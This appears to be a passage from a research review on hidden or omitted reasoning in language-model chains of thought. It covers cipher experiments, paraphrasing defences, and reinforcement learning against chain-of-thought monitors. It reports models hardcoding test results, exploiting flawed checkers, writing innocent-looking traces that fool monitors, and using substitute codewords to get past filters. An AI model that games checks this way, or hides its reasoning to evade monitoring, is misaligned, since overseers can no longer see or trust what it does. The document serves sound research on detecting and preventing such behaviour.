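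The method needs no labelled traces, no knowledge of the cipher and no copy of the original model. But because it reads activations, a success shows that the model represented certain words while writing, whether or not the text contains them. A developer who wants to know what the text contains still needs a decoder that reads text. With ROT-13, the represented and written words match, because the text is a letter-for-letter copy of the English. They could differ in other cases, and one example in the paper may already show this. For a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the trace named Hillary Clinton, but the lens repeatedly returned "Cond", and the reconstruction named Condoleezza Rice as the office-holder. The model may have considered Rice without writing her name.

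The simple cipher may also make the method look more effective than it is. ROT-13 maps directly onto English, and the training used translations of the model's own English reasoning. Fang and Marks note that their limited fine-tuning may have left most of the model's internal processing unchanged, with the cipher added near the end. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words at all, in which case the lens would not return recognizable words. Fang and Marks also tried activation probes for particular people and states, and these too responded most strongly where the ciphered text mentioned the person or state.

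### Readers with and without the code

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* uses several planted codes to test the steganographic gap, the extra usable information that a reader gets from knowing the code. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized open model, wrote traces for school maths problems (GSM8K), harder multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and puzzles about a series of coin flips. The researchers then encoded a random share of the words in ROT-13. The Receiver, representing a reader who knows the code, was the same model reading the original trace. The Sentinel was another copy reading the ciphered version. Both had to answer immediately, without reasoning of their own, so any improvement over seeing the question alone came from the trace.

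The table shows how much of the Receiver's improvement the Sentinel missed, which is the normalised gap as a percentage.

| Share of words in cipher | Coin flips | School maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| 80% | 54% | 88% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap grows with the amount of cipher, as it should if it measures hidden information, but it grows faster on some tasks than others. With half the words in cipher, the Sentinel still got four fifths of the benefit on coin flips but less than half on MMLU-Pro. This is probably because a coin-flip trace has only two possible answers and keeps restating the position of the coin, so a reader can lose many words and still follow it.

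When the Sentinel is a weaker model, the gap can fail to reveal a code that is present. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers only 15% of the school maths problems unaided, against 32% for the larger model, so it has more to gain from a trace. With plain traces it gained 78 percentage points and the larger model gained 59, for a gap of −19 points. The gap was still slightly negative with a quarter of the words in cipher and turned positive only at 30%, so a negative gap does not prove that a trace is clean.

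The researchers normally spelled out numbers before ciphering the text, because ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged. When they skipped that step, the Sentinel could read the answer from the digits, and the gap on school maths was less than one percentage point even though every word was in cipher. Such a trace would look to a person like gibberish with numbers in it, but it hid almost nothing about the answer from a language model. The researchers also inserted a remark into half of the traces saying that the model knew it was being evaluated, and asked the readers whether the remark was present. On that question, the gap for the same kind of ciphered traces was 45 percentage points. A monitor that can follow a model's arithmetic may therefore be unable to read what the model writes about its circumstances.

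A second group of tests used models that wrote the code themselves. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one small model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to use "East" and "West" as well. A Sentinel that had none of the codewords missed 92% of the benefit of the four-word traces and 70% of that of the two-word traces. A Sentinel that had "Sun" and "Moon" missed only 29% of the benefit of the four-word traces, although it lacked the other two words. The number of unknown codewords is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader will miss.

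Models can also break codes this simple by thinking longer. The gap shrank when the researchers made ordinary Qwen models think longer about the two-word traces by adding the word "Wait" whenever the models were about to stop. The models also stated the meaning of "Sun" and "Moon" more often, so at least part of the improvement came from breaking the code.

In the most realistic test, based on a set-up by Stickland and Korbak (2025), the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its traces in a letter-substitution cipher. The model solved programming problems and hid in each program a flaw that only one secret input would trigger. Readers had to find that input from the trace. A reader model trained on 5,000 examples found it in 87% of cases, ordinary GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-5 in 30%. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.1, but it often returned an empty reply to cipher text, which the researchers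 suspect results from its safety training. Much of its gap may therefore reflect refusal rather than inability to read the cipher. Ordinary GPT-4.1 may have done so well partly because this cipher, too, leaves digits unchanged and the secrets consisted largely of numbers. The researchers excluded traces that contained the whole secret in plain text, but fragments could have remained.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* says the normalised gap rises steadily with training in this test, but its data show this only for GPT-5. With 6,000 examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 reached its maximum of 1. By then the trained model's own success rate had fallen to 24%, so the gap had shrunk from 56 to 24 percentage points.

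A trace can also contain a code that isn't secret. In the loan experiment described earlier, the tone of the trained model's summaries depended on the applicant's nationality. Both the trained model and its untrained original predicted the loan decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy, and the original gained about twice as much from them. The trained model had learned to convey the decision without mentioning nationality, but anyone who can recognise a negative tone could read it.

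### Rewording the trace

These tests all require a second reader, but an older one needs only the model and a way of rewording its trace. If a model hides information in its choice of words, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should remove that information, and the model should do worse when it continues from the paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the exact wording made little difference to how well the models of the time did on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt inferred that those models were unlikely to be using a code on those problems.

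They also studied paraphrasing as a defence. An encoder hid a random string of bits in an answer, a paraphraser reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The encoding methods included statistical watermarks, invented acronyms, a stated age and a choice of opening sentence. Roger and Greenblatt used how often the whole string survived to estimate how many bits got through. For example, if a 30-bit string survives one time in ten, the estimate is about 2.5 bits. The estimate is somewhat low because a partly recovered string counts as a complete loss.

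Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best methods to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly a thousand characters). One condition was that the paraphraser be too weak to notice the code and carry it over. In most experiments, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase text from GPT-4. Three bits can distinguish only eight possibilities, far too few for a long hidden calculation, especially if a developer paraphrases a trace in stages as the model writes it. But a model needs only one bit to record a decision to weaken a test.

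The experiments of 2026 show more precisely where paraphrasing fails. In the steganographic gap experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B was fine-tuned to hide an applicant's nationality in a loan summary in six different ways. Nationality determined the correct loan decision, while the applicant's finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. A paraphraser then reworded the summaries under two prompts. Under the mild prompt, adapted from Anthropic's work, it was to use a standard style and keep all details. Under the aggressive prompt, it was to disrupt every possible hiding place, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of the model that knew the code. The last gives its lead, in percentage points, over a decoder trained only on ordinary summaries.

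| How the summary indicated nationality | Original | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording | Gap on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% | 28 |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% | 27 |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% | 48 |
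| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28 |

The mild prompt fully removed only one code and left the capital letters in the headings. The aggressive prompt disrupted the four codes based on form, but had little effect on the two based on meaning. No faithful paraphrase could remove those two, because if a summary presents a degree as a sign of overqualification, a faithful rewording must too.

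The aggressive prompt also damaged the content. A language model judge found that 16% of the summaries had lost or changed relevant information, compared with 3% under the mild prompt. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the figure unchanged, a twelvefold error. In another, 12 years in a job became "a decade and a half". On summaries without any code, accuracy fell by about 3 points overall, but the share of correct rejections fell from 67% to 59% because vague wording hid the high expenses that justified rejection.

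Performance can therefore drop after rewording because a code or facts were lost, and it can stay the same because there was no code or because the code survived. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* makes the same objection to a more elaborate test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic paraphrased correct traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned two copies of the model from before that training, one on the original traces and one on the paraphrases. If the second copy does as well as the first on new problems, this suggests that the original wording contained nothing else the model needed, but the second copy could also have learned a code that survived paraphrasing, or the first could have failed to learn a code from the available traces.

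The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but two of the gaps were larger than secrecy alone would produce. When the code was in the headings, part of the gap came from the summaries' unfamiliar style. When the code used invented risk categories, the summaries listed missing credit histories and collateral as problems, although the application form had never asked for them. The model given the code could ignore these criticisms, but the ordinary decoder treated them as valid and did little better than chance.

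Critics of paraphrasing have shown that it can fail, but they have not yet shown that it usually does. The researchers acknowledge that codes that emerge during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt, and that a maths trace has fewer places to hide a meaning than a loan summary.

Rewording can also translate a code. In a further coin-flip experiment, the researchers trained a small paraphraser on the four-codeword traces and rewarded it for reducing the gap while keeping the Receiver's answers unchanged. The benefit to a Sentinel without the codewords rose from about 4 percentage points to 48, close to the Receiver's 51. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answers unchanged left the Sentinel's benefit at about 5 points. The successful training required a Receiver that could already use the code, but in practice the model under investigation can be the Receiver.

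### Telling three faults apart

A rewording test checks for codes but gives little evidence about omissions. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) combine it with two other tests. They measure how probable the model's answer is after its own trace, then measure the probability of the same answer after removing the trace, rewording it, or replacing it with one of the same length from an unrelated task.

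Liu and colleagues use these tests to distinguish three faults. In encoded reasoning, the trace contains the steps in a form that an ordinary reader can't follow. In internalised reasoning, the model works out the answer in its activations while it writes a trace about something else. In after-the-fact reasoning, the model has its answer before it starts the trace, which only justifies that answer. The table shows what they expect to happen to the answer's probability in each case.

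| | Trace removed | Trace reworded | Unrelated trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy reasoning | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| Encoded reasoning | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalised reasoning | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| After-the-fact reasoning | Unchanged | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The relevant steps appear in the text only for the first two rows. A developer who finds internalised or after-the-fact reasoning knows that a better reader of the trace won't recover how the model got its answer.

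Each score compares the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale. For removal and replacement it is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{after}}}{-(\log p_{\text{before}}+\log p_{\text{after}})}$$

and for rewording the sign is reversed. A score of 0 means that the change made no difference. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. The scale magnifies small changes near certainty, though, so a fall from 99% to 97% already scores 0.50.

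Liu and colleagues built a model organism for each fault by fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks. The tasks were rearranging a string of ones and zeros, calculating dates and finding the largest island in a grid. Another small model solved fewer than one in five of these problems without a trace and more than nine in ten with one, so the reasoning should matter. For encoded reasoning, they rewrote the traces with a codebook that, for example, changed "1" to "minnow" and "5" to "shark" in the island task. For internalised reasoning, they paired each question and its correct answer with a trace about a different task. For after-the-fact reasoning, they put the correct answer in the prompt.

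Each test detected the fault it was designed to detect. Compared with an ordinary fine-tuned model, the after-the-fact model came to depend less on having a trace, the encoded model became more sensitive to wording, and the internalised model became less sensitive to an unrelated trace. The signals developed at different speeds. The effect of rewording was clearest early in training and later faded, notably in the island task, so a developer who tested only the finished model might have missed the code. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend running the tests throughout training.

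The effect of rewording was also small. In a comparison of paraphrasers, the encoded model's average score lay between −0.02 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With such a score, an answer that started at 90% would fall to roughly 89%. An effect of that size can be detected in an average over many traces but not in a single trace. Perhaps the paraphrasers, which were instructed to preserve meaning, treated "minnows" and "sharks" as ordinary nouns and mostly kept them.

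The after-the-fact case is easy to diagnose because the model still had the correct answer in its prompt when Liu and colleagues removed the trace, so it had little need to reason. A model that had settled on its answer internally would be harder to diagnose. The encoded and internalised models were also difficult to train without losing accuracy, which may explain why some scores did not change as expected. Removing or replacing a trace also puts any model in an unfamiliar situation, which can lower the probability of its answer even if its reasoning is healthy.

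### Tokens without a message

In internalised reasoning, the model needs a trace but not its content, because a language model performs one round of internal computation for each token (a word or word fragment), and later rounds can use the activations from earlier ones. Writing more tokens gives the model more rounds, whatever the tokens are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that models trained for the purpose kept up their performance when rows of meaningless dots replaced their reasoning.

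If every trace is the same row of dots, the trace has no mutual information with anything, so a decoder trained on the text would correctly find nothing, even with unlimited data. The model would still do worse without the dots. Showing that a model needs its trace therefore doesn't show that the trace contains a message, encoded or otherwise. To test whether the content matters, an experiment has to change it while keeping the length the same, as Liu and colleagues did with unrelated traces.

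Empty tokens don't always help. Randomly chosen opening sentences did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, and Liu and colleagues report that researchers had so far shown internalised reasoning only in heavily fine-tuned models.

### Codes that nobody planted

Experiments with planted codes test readers under favourable conditions, because the researchers know that a code exists, what it is about and which traces contain it. They can therefore choose the right question and label the data. Each planted code also has a single purpose and usually a single form. A code that arose in training might combine word choice, formatting and emphasis, vary with the context, or concern something that nobody thought to ask about.

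*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* proves that this last problem can't be fully solved. For any finite list of questions, there is a possible code with a steganographic gap of zero on every question in the list and a positive gap on a question outside it. Longer lists allow fewer such codes.

The same paper shows that an audit can fail even when it asks the right question, if it leaves out part of the model's normal surroundings. Suppose a trace hides a 0 or a 1, a setting on the company's servers is also 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the agent weakens the test only if the two differ. If the audit omits the setting, even a reader who can decode the trace can't predict what the agent will do, so the gap is zero. If the audit includes the setting, that reader can predict the action every time. The model's awareness of whether it is being tested could have the same effect as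 the setting.

Experiments with planted codes also provide little evidence about how often codes arise by themselves, though the difficulty of planting them is some evidence that they don't arise easily. Two of Roger and Greenblatt's six runs failed even though the training examples demonstrated the code. In the coin-flip experiments, the prompt gave the model its codewords, but the model settled on one word for heads and one for tails until the researchers added a reward for using more. The small model in the loan experiment did not discover how to use tone until researchers trained it specifically to do so.

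But these experiments used small models and short training runs. Farquhar and colleagues, who designed the original loan experiment, trained a more capable model for longer. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, their model first used a tone that anyone could read, and after many more training steps switched to a code that the original model, before this training, could not use as well.

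The planted omissions are cruder than the ones a developer has most reason to worry about. Liu and colleagues replaced entire traces with text on another subject, but an agent could reason openly about a date-parsing bug and leave out only its decision to weaken the test. Such an agent still needs its trace, can work from a paraphrase of it and would do badly with an unrelated one, so its reasoning could look healthy on all three tests.

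## What happens to the information when models are trained against a monitor

In the experiments with planted codes, researchers decided what a model would hide and how. In reinforcement learning against a monitor, training determines both. The model gets more reward when the monitor flags nothing, which can happen if it writes the telltale steps in another form or omits them. OpenAI's 2025 experiment could not show which had happened, because GPT-4o was the only reader of the traces. Anwar and colleagues ran similar experiments on small open models and added the model itself as a second reader.

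### Three tasks with a flaw in the scoring

Each of their three main tasks has a scoring rule that a model can satisfy without doing the work.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a set of 974 short programming exercises with three tests each. The model received two of the tests and was rewarded for passing them, so it could earn the reward by hardcoding the two expected results. The third test, which was hidden from the model, checked whether its code was general.

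Anwar and colleagues filtered the BigMath collection of maths problems, keeping about 62,000 that a small Llama model had rarely solved. The checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

In the Lean4 task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It received a reward if the translation compiled. A theorem that only states `True` compiles, whatever the original statement was. A separate language model judged whether each translation was faithful, but its verdict did not affect this reward.

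Anwar and colleagues made two of the flaws easy to find. They first fine-tuned the MBPP model on code that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden one, and they stated in the BigMath prompt that negative answers earn more reward. The results therefore show what happens to the traces of a model that cheats, but provide little evidence about how readily models start cheating.

The monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that was trained on MBPP and BigMath. On Lean4, its coding variant was trained instead. The monitor read the problem and the trace, but not the answer, and decided whether the trained model was cheating.

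The researchers varied the reward. The model earned the task reward only for passing the flawed check. The monitor reward also gave credit for traces that the monitor judged honest. An information bonus gave credit for traces that revealed something about the output. For comparison, the researchers tried an oracle reward, which used the true labels to reward the model whenever the monitor reached the correct verdict, and a true reward, which gave credit only for genuine solutions.

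The information bonus uses the estimate of mutual information described earlier, calculated from 16 attempts at each problem. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output so that outputs don't get a larger bonus just for being longer. They also cap the bonus.

The same estimate helps explain why a monitor is failing. If the estimate falls as the monitor fails, the trace probably contains less of the information. If it stays high, the trace may be written in a code.

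The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps, from three runs per row on MBPP and BigMath and two on Lean4.

| Task | Reward | Information estimate (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
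| BigMath | Task | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean4 | Task | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |

### How the monitor failed

Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the monitor useless on all three tasks. On MBPP, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to cheat while writing traces the monitor accepted. By the end, the monitor was right 28% of the time, the same as if it had approved every trace, because the model did not cheat in 28% of attempts.

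The 92% on MBPP without monitor pressure also needs careful interpretation. The model cheated in 96% of its attempts, so a monitor that always answered "cheating" would have done better. The monitor was also instructed to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as cheating, so it could reach the correct verdict on an almost empty trace.

The monitor failed on BigMath and Lean4 even when training used only the task reward. The monitor's accuracy ended at 32% and 16%, respectively. The traces read like real attempts at the problem, with correct intermediate steps, but the outputs exploited the flaw. Anwar and colleagues conclude that traces can become obfuscated without any training pressure on them. However, "obfuscated" may overstate the model's effort. Neither flaw takes any planning to exploit, so the model could work through the algebra as usual and then submit a negative number.

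The Lean4 result also held for Gemma-4-12B, a model from a different family. During training, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17% with the task reward alone and from 68% to 2% with the monitor reward added.

### Whether the information left the text

On BigMath, the estimate suggests that the models left the information out. It was lowest under monitor pressure, where the monitor also did worst. The pattern is clearer in the Gemma runs, where monitor pressure cut the estimate from 0.027 nats to 0.003, while the task reward alone cut it only from 0.031 to 0.025.

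Under monitor pressure, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy also tended to move together during training. Anwar and colleagues averaged and smoothed the runs, then calculated the correlation within a moving window of about 500 training steps. The correlation averaged 0.84 on MBPP and 0.48 on BigMath, but only 0.08 on Lean4. With the information bonus, it dropped to 0.19 on MBPP and −0.12 on BigMath. The high values fit the idea that the monitor failed because information disappeared, but two smoothed curves that drift in the same direction can correlate for other reasons, and the Lean4 correlation gives this explanation almost no support.

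The final figures for MBPP and Lean4 don't fit it well either. Anwar and colleagues write that monitor pressure lowers the estimate more than the task reward alone does on all three tasks, but at the end of training the estimate was slightly higher under monitor pressure on MBPP and Lean4. On Lean4 it was no lower than under the true reward (0.019), where the monitor was right 79% of the time.

One of the Lean4 traces suggests a simpler explanation than a secret code for why the monitor fails while the estimate stays unchanged. The model had to formalise an inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. In its trace, it named the inequality, stated it for two numbers and said it would give a step-by-step proof. It then output three theorems that stated only `True`, one of them named `AM_GM_inequality`. The trace helps to predict that name, which raises the estimate, but contains no hint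 of the cheating.

A low estimate can also mislead, because a trace can't provide much information about an output that hardly varies. When a model cheats in 99% of its attempts, as on BigMath, there are at most 0.07 bits of uncertainty about whether it will cheat, however clearly its traces disclose the cheating. The estimates also contain errors, since those for BigMath without the bonus are negative and true mutual information never is. A negative value means that the model assigned its outputs a lower probability after their own traces than after the group of 16 as a whole.

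### Traces that are easy to read but incomplete

Anwar and colleagues also rated the traces on two scores that Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). **Legibility** is how well a typical person without any aids can follow the reasoning in a trace. **Coverage** is how complete and detailed the trace is as an account of how the model reached its final answer. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated both on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility was above 3.9 on every task and under every reward. Coverage varied widely:

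| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Under the task reward on MBPP, the traces scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage. A person could follow the traces, but they did not account for the answer. They more likely omit the reasoning than contain it in a cipher such as ROT-13, which would have lowered the legibility score. A subtler code could still get full marks for legibility, for example if the model signaled a weakened test by opening the trace with "To begin". But if the model were using such a code to choose between different outputs, the information estimate should have been well above 0.002 nats.

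Leaving out the reasoning lowers accuracy on MBPP only slightly. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 68.4% of the exercises on the first attempt without a reasoning trace and 69.4% with one.

A dishonest trace can still have a high coverage score. Monitor pressure doubled coverage on MBPP and raised it by half on BigMath while the monitor's accuracy collapsed, so a developer tracking only coverage would have missed the failure. The MBPP monitor flagged sparse traces, so the model learned to write fuller ones, and the models under monitor pressure wrote the longest traces. On BigMath, a derivation can look complete even if the submitted answer doesn't follow from it.

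### Paying for informative traces

The information bonus needs no labels because it rewards information about the whole output, whatever a monitor might later look for. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds material to a trace and this raises the trace's mutual information with the output, an ideal monitor becomes no worse at predicting any attribute of the output and better at predicting at least one. The theorem does not identify which attribute becomes easier to predict, and real training can also delete material.

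In the experiments, the bonus kept the monitor's accuracy at 89% on MBPP and 94% on BigMath, even though the model was still rewarded for satisfying the monitor. With the oracle reward, which requires true labels, accuracy was 94% on both. However, the model found genuine solutions to fewer BigMath problems with the bonus (19%) than with the oracle reward (26%).

On Lean4, the monitor was right only 51% of the time with the bonus and 81% with the oracle reward. Some of its errors may arise because any unfaithful translation that compiles is labeled as cheating, while the monitor is instructed to excuse honest mistakes. In one of the successes, the monitor flagged a translation of a theorem about polynomials of any degree. The model had fixed the degree at five and written in its trace that this "significantly distorts the original statement". In one of the failures, the monitor approved a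 translation of the claim that 1729 is the smallest number with a certain property. The trace contained a reasonable plan, but the translation got the "smallest" condition wrong.

A model could also earn the bonus by copying its output into the trace. On Lean4, 53% of traces contained the complete output after training with the bonus, compared with none after training with the true reward. Deleting the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy, so copying does not explain why the bonus helped. Half of the copies began more than 58% of the way through the trace, which is consistent with the model drafting its translation before submitting it.

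Anwar and colleagues then tested whether a larger model would exploit the bonus when told about it. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on science questions with a description of the bonus in the prompt. The share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 26% with a detailed description and to 55% with a vaguer one. Another language model classified only about 1% of the traces as deliberate attempts to exploit the scoring, and the information estimate changed little.

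When Anwar and colleagues set the cap on the bonus too high for a version of Qwen with about three billion parameters, its traces became very simple and many of its outputs contained no real attempt at the exercise.

### Equations the model has to work out

Anwar and colleagues designed a fourth task in which, unlike on MBPP, a model can't earn the full reward while explaining itself honestly. The model solves equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and the monitor reads the trace and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The model earns the full reward when its answer is correct but the monitor predicted it would be wrong.

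With the task reward alone, the 3B model wrote out all the steps in about 150 tokens and solved nearly all the equations. When the monitor reward was added, the monitor rejected almost every trace, the traces shrank to about 100 tokens, the information estimate fell, and accuracy dropped to almost 60%. In one trace for 59p + 2 = 3896, the model compared the equation to 59 groups of items plus two more and did no arithmetic, then gave the correct answer, 66. It had done the subtraction and division internally, but it could not always do so, which is why accuracy fell. Here the monitor's failure, the lower estimate and the visible gaps all suggest that the model left steps out of its traces.

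Adding the information bonus led to three different outcomes over five runs:

- In one run, the model gave up on misleading the monitor. Its traces grew to about 400 tokens and showed nearly every step, and it solved almost all the equations.
- In three runs, it left out fewer steps than before but sometimes wrote a false one and ignored it. One trace took a square root where it should have divided, yet the final answer was correct. Anwar and colleagues call this a weak form of steganography, because the model disregards the error and the monitor does not.
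- In one run, the model wrote traces that bore little visible relation to the equation, such as a story in Korean about travel costs between cities. The information estimate was by far the highest of all the runs, but the model got most of the equations wrong.

The last run is the only sign of an extreme code in these experiments, and it is hard to interpret. Its monitor had different instructions, which were to accept traces that seemed incomplete, so leaving out steps no longer worked well. The high estimate may also be partly due to the wrong answers, because a trace can help predict its answer when the 16 attempts end in different wrong numbers, but can add little information when they all end in the same correct one.

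The 7B model could mislead the monitor almost completely and still solve the equations. With the information bonus, its accuracy improved, but the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of its traces. When the monitor had the stricter instructions against omission, the model took much longer to mislead it but eventually did so in 90% of cases. Adding the bonus then restored the monitor's accuracy almost fully. With the same instructions, the 3B model had ended up writing traces in Korean, while the 7B model ended up writing plain ones.

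These results come from three to five runs per setting, and Anwar and colleagues excluded runs in which the model reasoned outside the designated part of the response. One run in five is too little evidence to estimate how often such codes arise.

### Why the bonus does not penalise private codes

The bonus depends on how well the model itself can predict its output from its trace. Suppose, for simplicity, that the date-parsing agent has only two possible outputs. It weakens the test in half of its 16 attempts and repairs the function in the other half, and each trace determines which. The actual output then has a probability of 100% after its own trace and an average of 50% across all 16 traces, so the estimate is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69 nats. The result is the same whether the traces state the plan in English or signal it with "To begin" and "First".

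The bonus therefore discourages omission but does nothing to keep a trace readable for anyone else. If the monitor also penalizes readable steps, the model would earn the highest total reward by using a private code, provided it could learn one and still do the task.

Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor. In the example, a monitor that doesn't know the code would assign each output a 50% probability after every trace, so the estimate would be zero. They did not try this, and they expect it to make both estimation and training harder.

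### Substitutes for forbidden words

Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, used a much simpler monitor, which searched the trace for forbidden strings and reduced the reward when it found them. The models needed their traces to solve the problems but had to write them without the usual words.

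In one task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In successful runs it used a pair of letters instead, such as R and L. To test whether the model relied on these letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning trace. Accuracy stayed at 98% with a neutral opening, "Flip 1:", but fell close to guessing when the opening always gave the first result as R (56%) or always as L (55%). The letters therefore carried the coin's position from one step to the next.

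In a multiplication task, the filter first banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. As the list of banned strings grew to about 70, the model switched to other multiplication signs not yet on it.

These substitutes worked as codes only against the filter. A person or a prompted monitor could work out most of them from context, as Schulz and colleagues also point out. The experiments show that information can stay in a trace under pressure, but not that an ordinary language model would be unable to read it.

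Skaf and colleagues also made it hard for the models to leave the information out. They chose tasks that require a trace, and in the coin and multiplication tasks they penalised responses of 30 tokens or fewer. Even so, the model found a working substitute in only one of the three main coin-flip runs. It learned faster when the prompt suggested codewords or when the researchers mixed ready-made solutions into the training data, so the main obstacle seems to have been discovering a code.

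A third task tested whether such habits generalized. A 7B model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and lost reward for writing their names. It replaced the names with initials, nicknames, general nouns and other substitutes, and did the same with names that had never appeared in training, almost as soon as the penalties began. Its scores dipped when it stopped using names and recovered as it started using substitutes.

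Omission can also spread between tasks. In other experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three kinds of multiple-choice question with leaked hints. They rewarded the models for exploiting the hints and penalised traces that admitted it. In the clearest runs, the models also exploited hints on a fourth kind of question and on medical questions, neither of which was in the training data. The monitor flagged almost none of those traces. Penalising only the summary that the user sees had a similar effect. The models could exploit these hints without a trace, so the results may not carry over to harder forms of cheating.

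### Why innocent-looking codes are hard to learn

A code that could fool a capable monitor would have to look like ordinary text. Schulz and colleagues distinguish three skills such a code might involve. In steganographic messaging, a model uses ordinary text to hide values it already has. In encoded reasoning, as they use the term, it calculates in an illegible format without disguising it as ordinary text. In steganographic reasoning, it calculates step by step inside text that appears to be about something else.

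One experiment switched off the trace and used the visible answer instead, to rule out that a model fails only because it has little control over its trace. The model answered an ordinary question while keeping track of a hidden calculation, and recorded each intermediate result in the formatting of the answer. In the simplest calculation, the hidden value is 0 or 1, and each step either keeps or flips it. GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious the answer looked, and suspicious answers received less reward.

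With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred steps, but it did not learn steganographic reasoning reliably. After 760 steps, it recorded 69% of the hidden values correctly, against 50% for guessing. It got the first of the five values right but was near chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first values internally and wrote them down, but never learned to read them back and continue from them.

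Reinforcement learning can fail because the model never happens to produce the right behaviour, so Schulz and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on correct examples. When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for messaging. On one task, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 steps for messaging and 10,200 for steganographic reasoning. Several models never learned steganographic reasoning within the researchers' limits. The researchers suspect that it requires too much at once, since the model may have to decode the last value, update it, encode the result and continue the visible answer, all while producing a single token. They did not test this explanation.

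One visible task, the knapsack problem, was an exception. In this task, the model tries several ways of packing items of different weights and picks the best. Which packings it tries is largely arbitrary, so it can use the choice to record hidden values without disturbing the visible task. The same Qwen model learned to record all nine hidden values correctly in about 20 steps. GPT-5.5 did it from instructions and examples alone, and got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. When Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value in the reinforcement learning runs, the error carried through to later values, so those models were probably using the record to calculate.

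These tests measure what models can learn with a lot of help. The researchers told the models to hide a calculation, usually gave them a code, and in most of the reinforcement-learning runs rewarded each correct value. A model that fails under these conditions seems unlikely to develop such a code by accident. But Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models only with instructions and examples, and they note that the records of AI agents contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

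### When models omit and when they substitute

The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the model needs the trace. Cheating on MBPP, BigMath and Lean4 takes no reasoning, so a model can leave the cheating out of its trace without losing anything. A small model tracking a coin through many flips needs to write down the coin's position, and it can use other words when a filter bans two. The equations are an intermediate case, because the 3B model lost accuracy when it left out steps it needed, while the 7B model could do without them.

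Small models therefore seem to leave the relevant steps out by default when a prompted monitor reads the whole trace and they can do those steps internally. A decoder trained on the text couldn't recover the missing steps, although activation probes might. The evidence is weaker for long calculations that a model can't do internally. In those cases the model can show the steps, fail at the task or find a code, and the five runs with the 3B model and the information bonus included examples of each.

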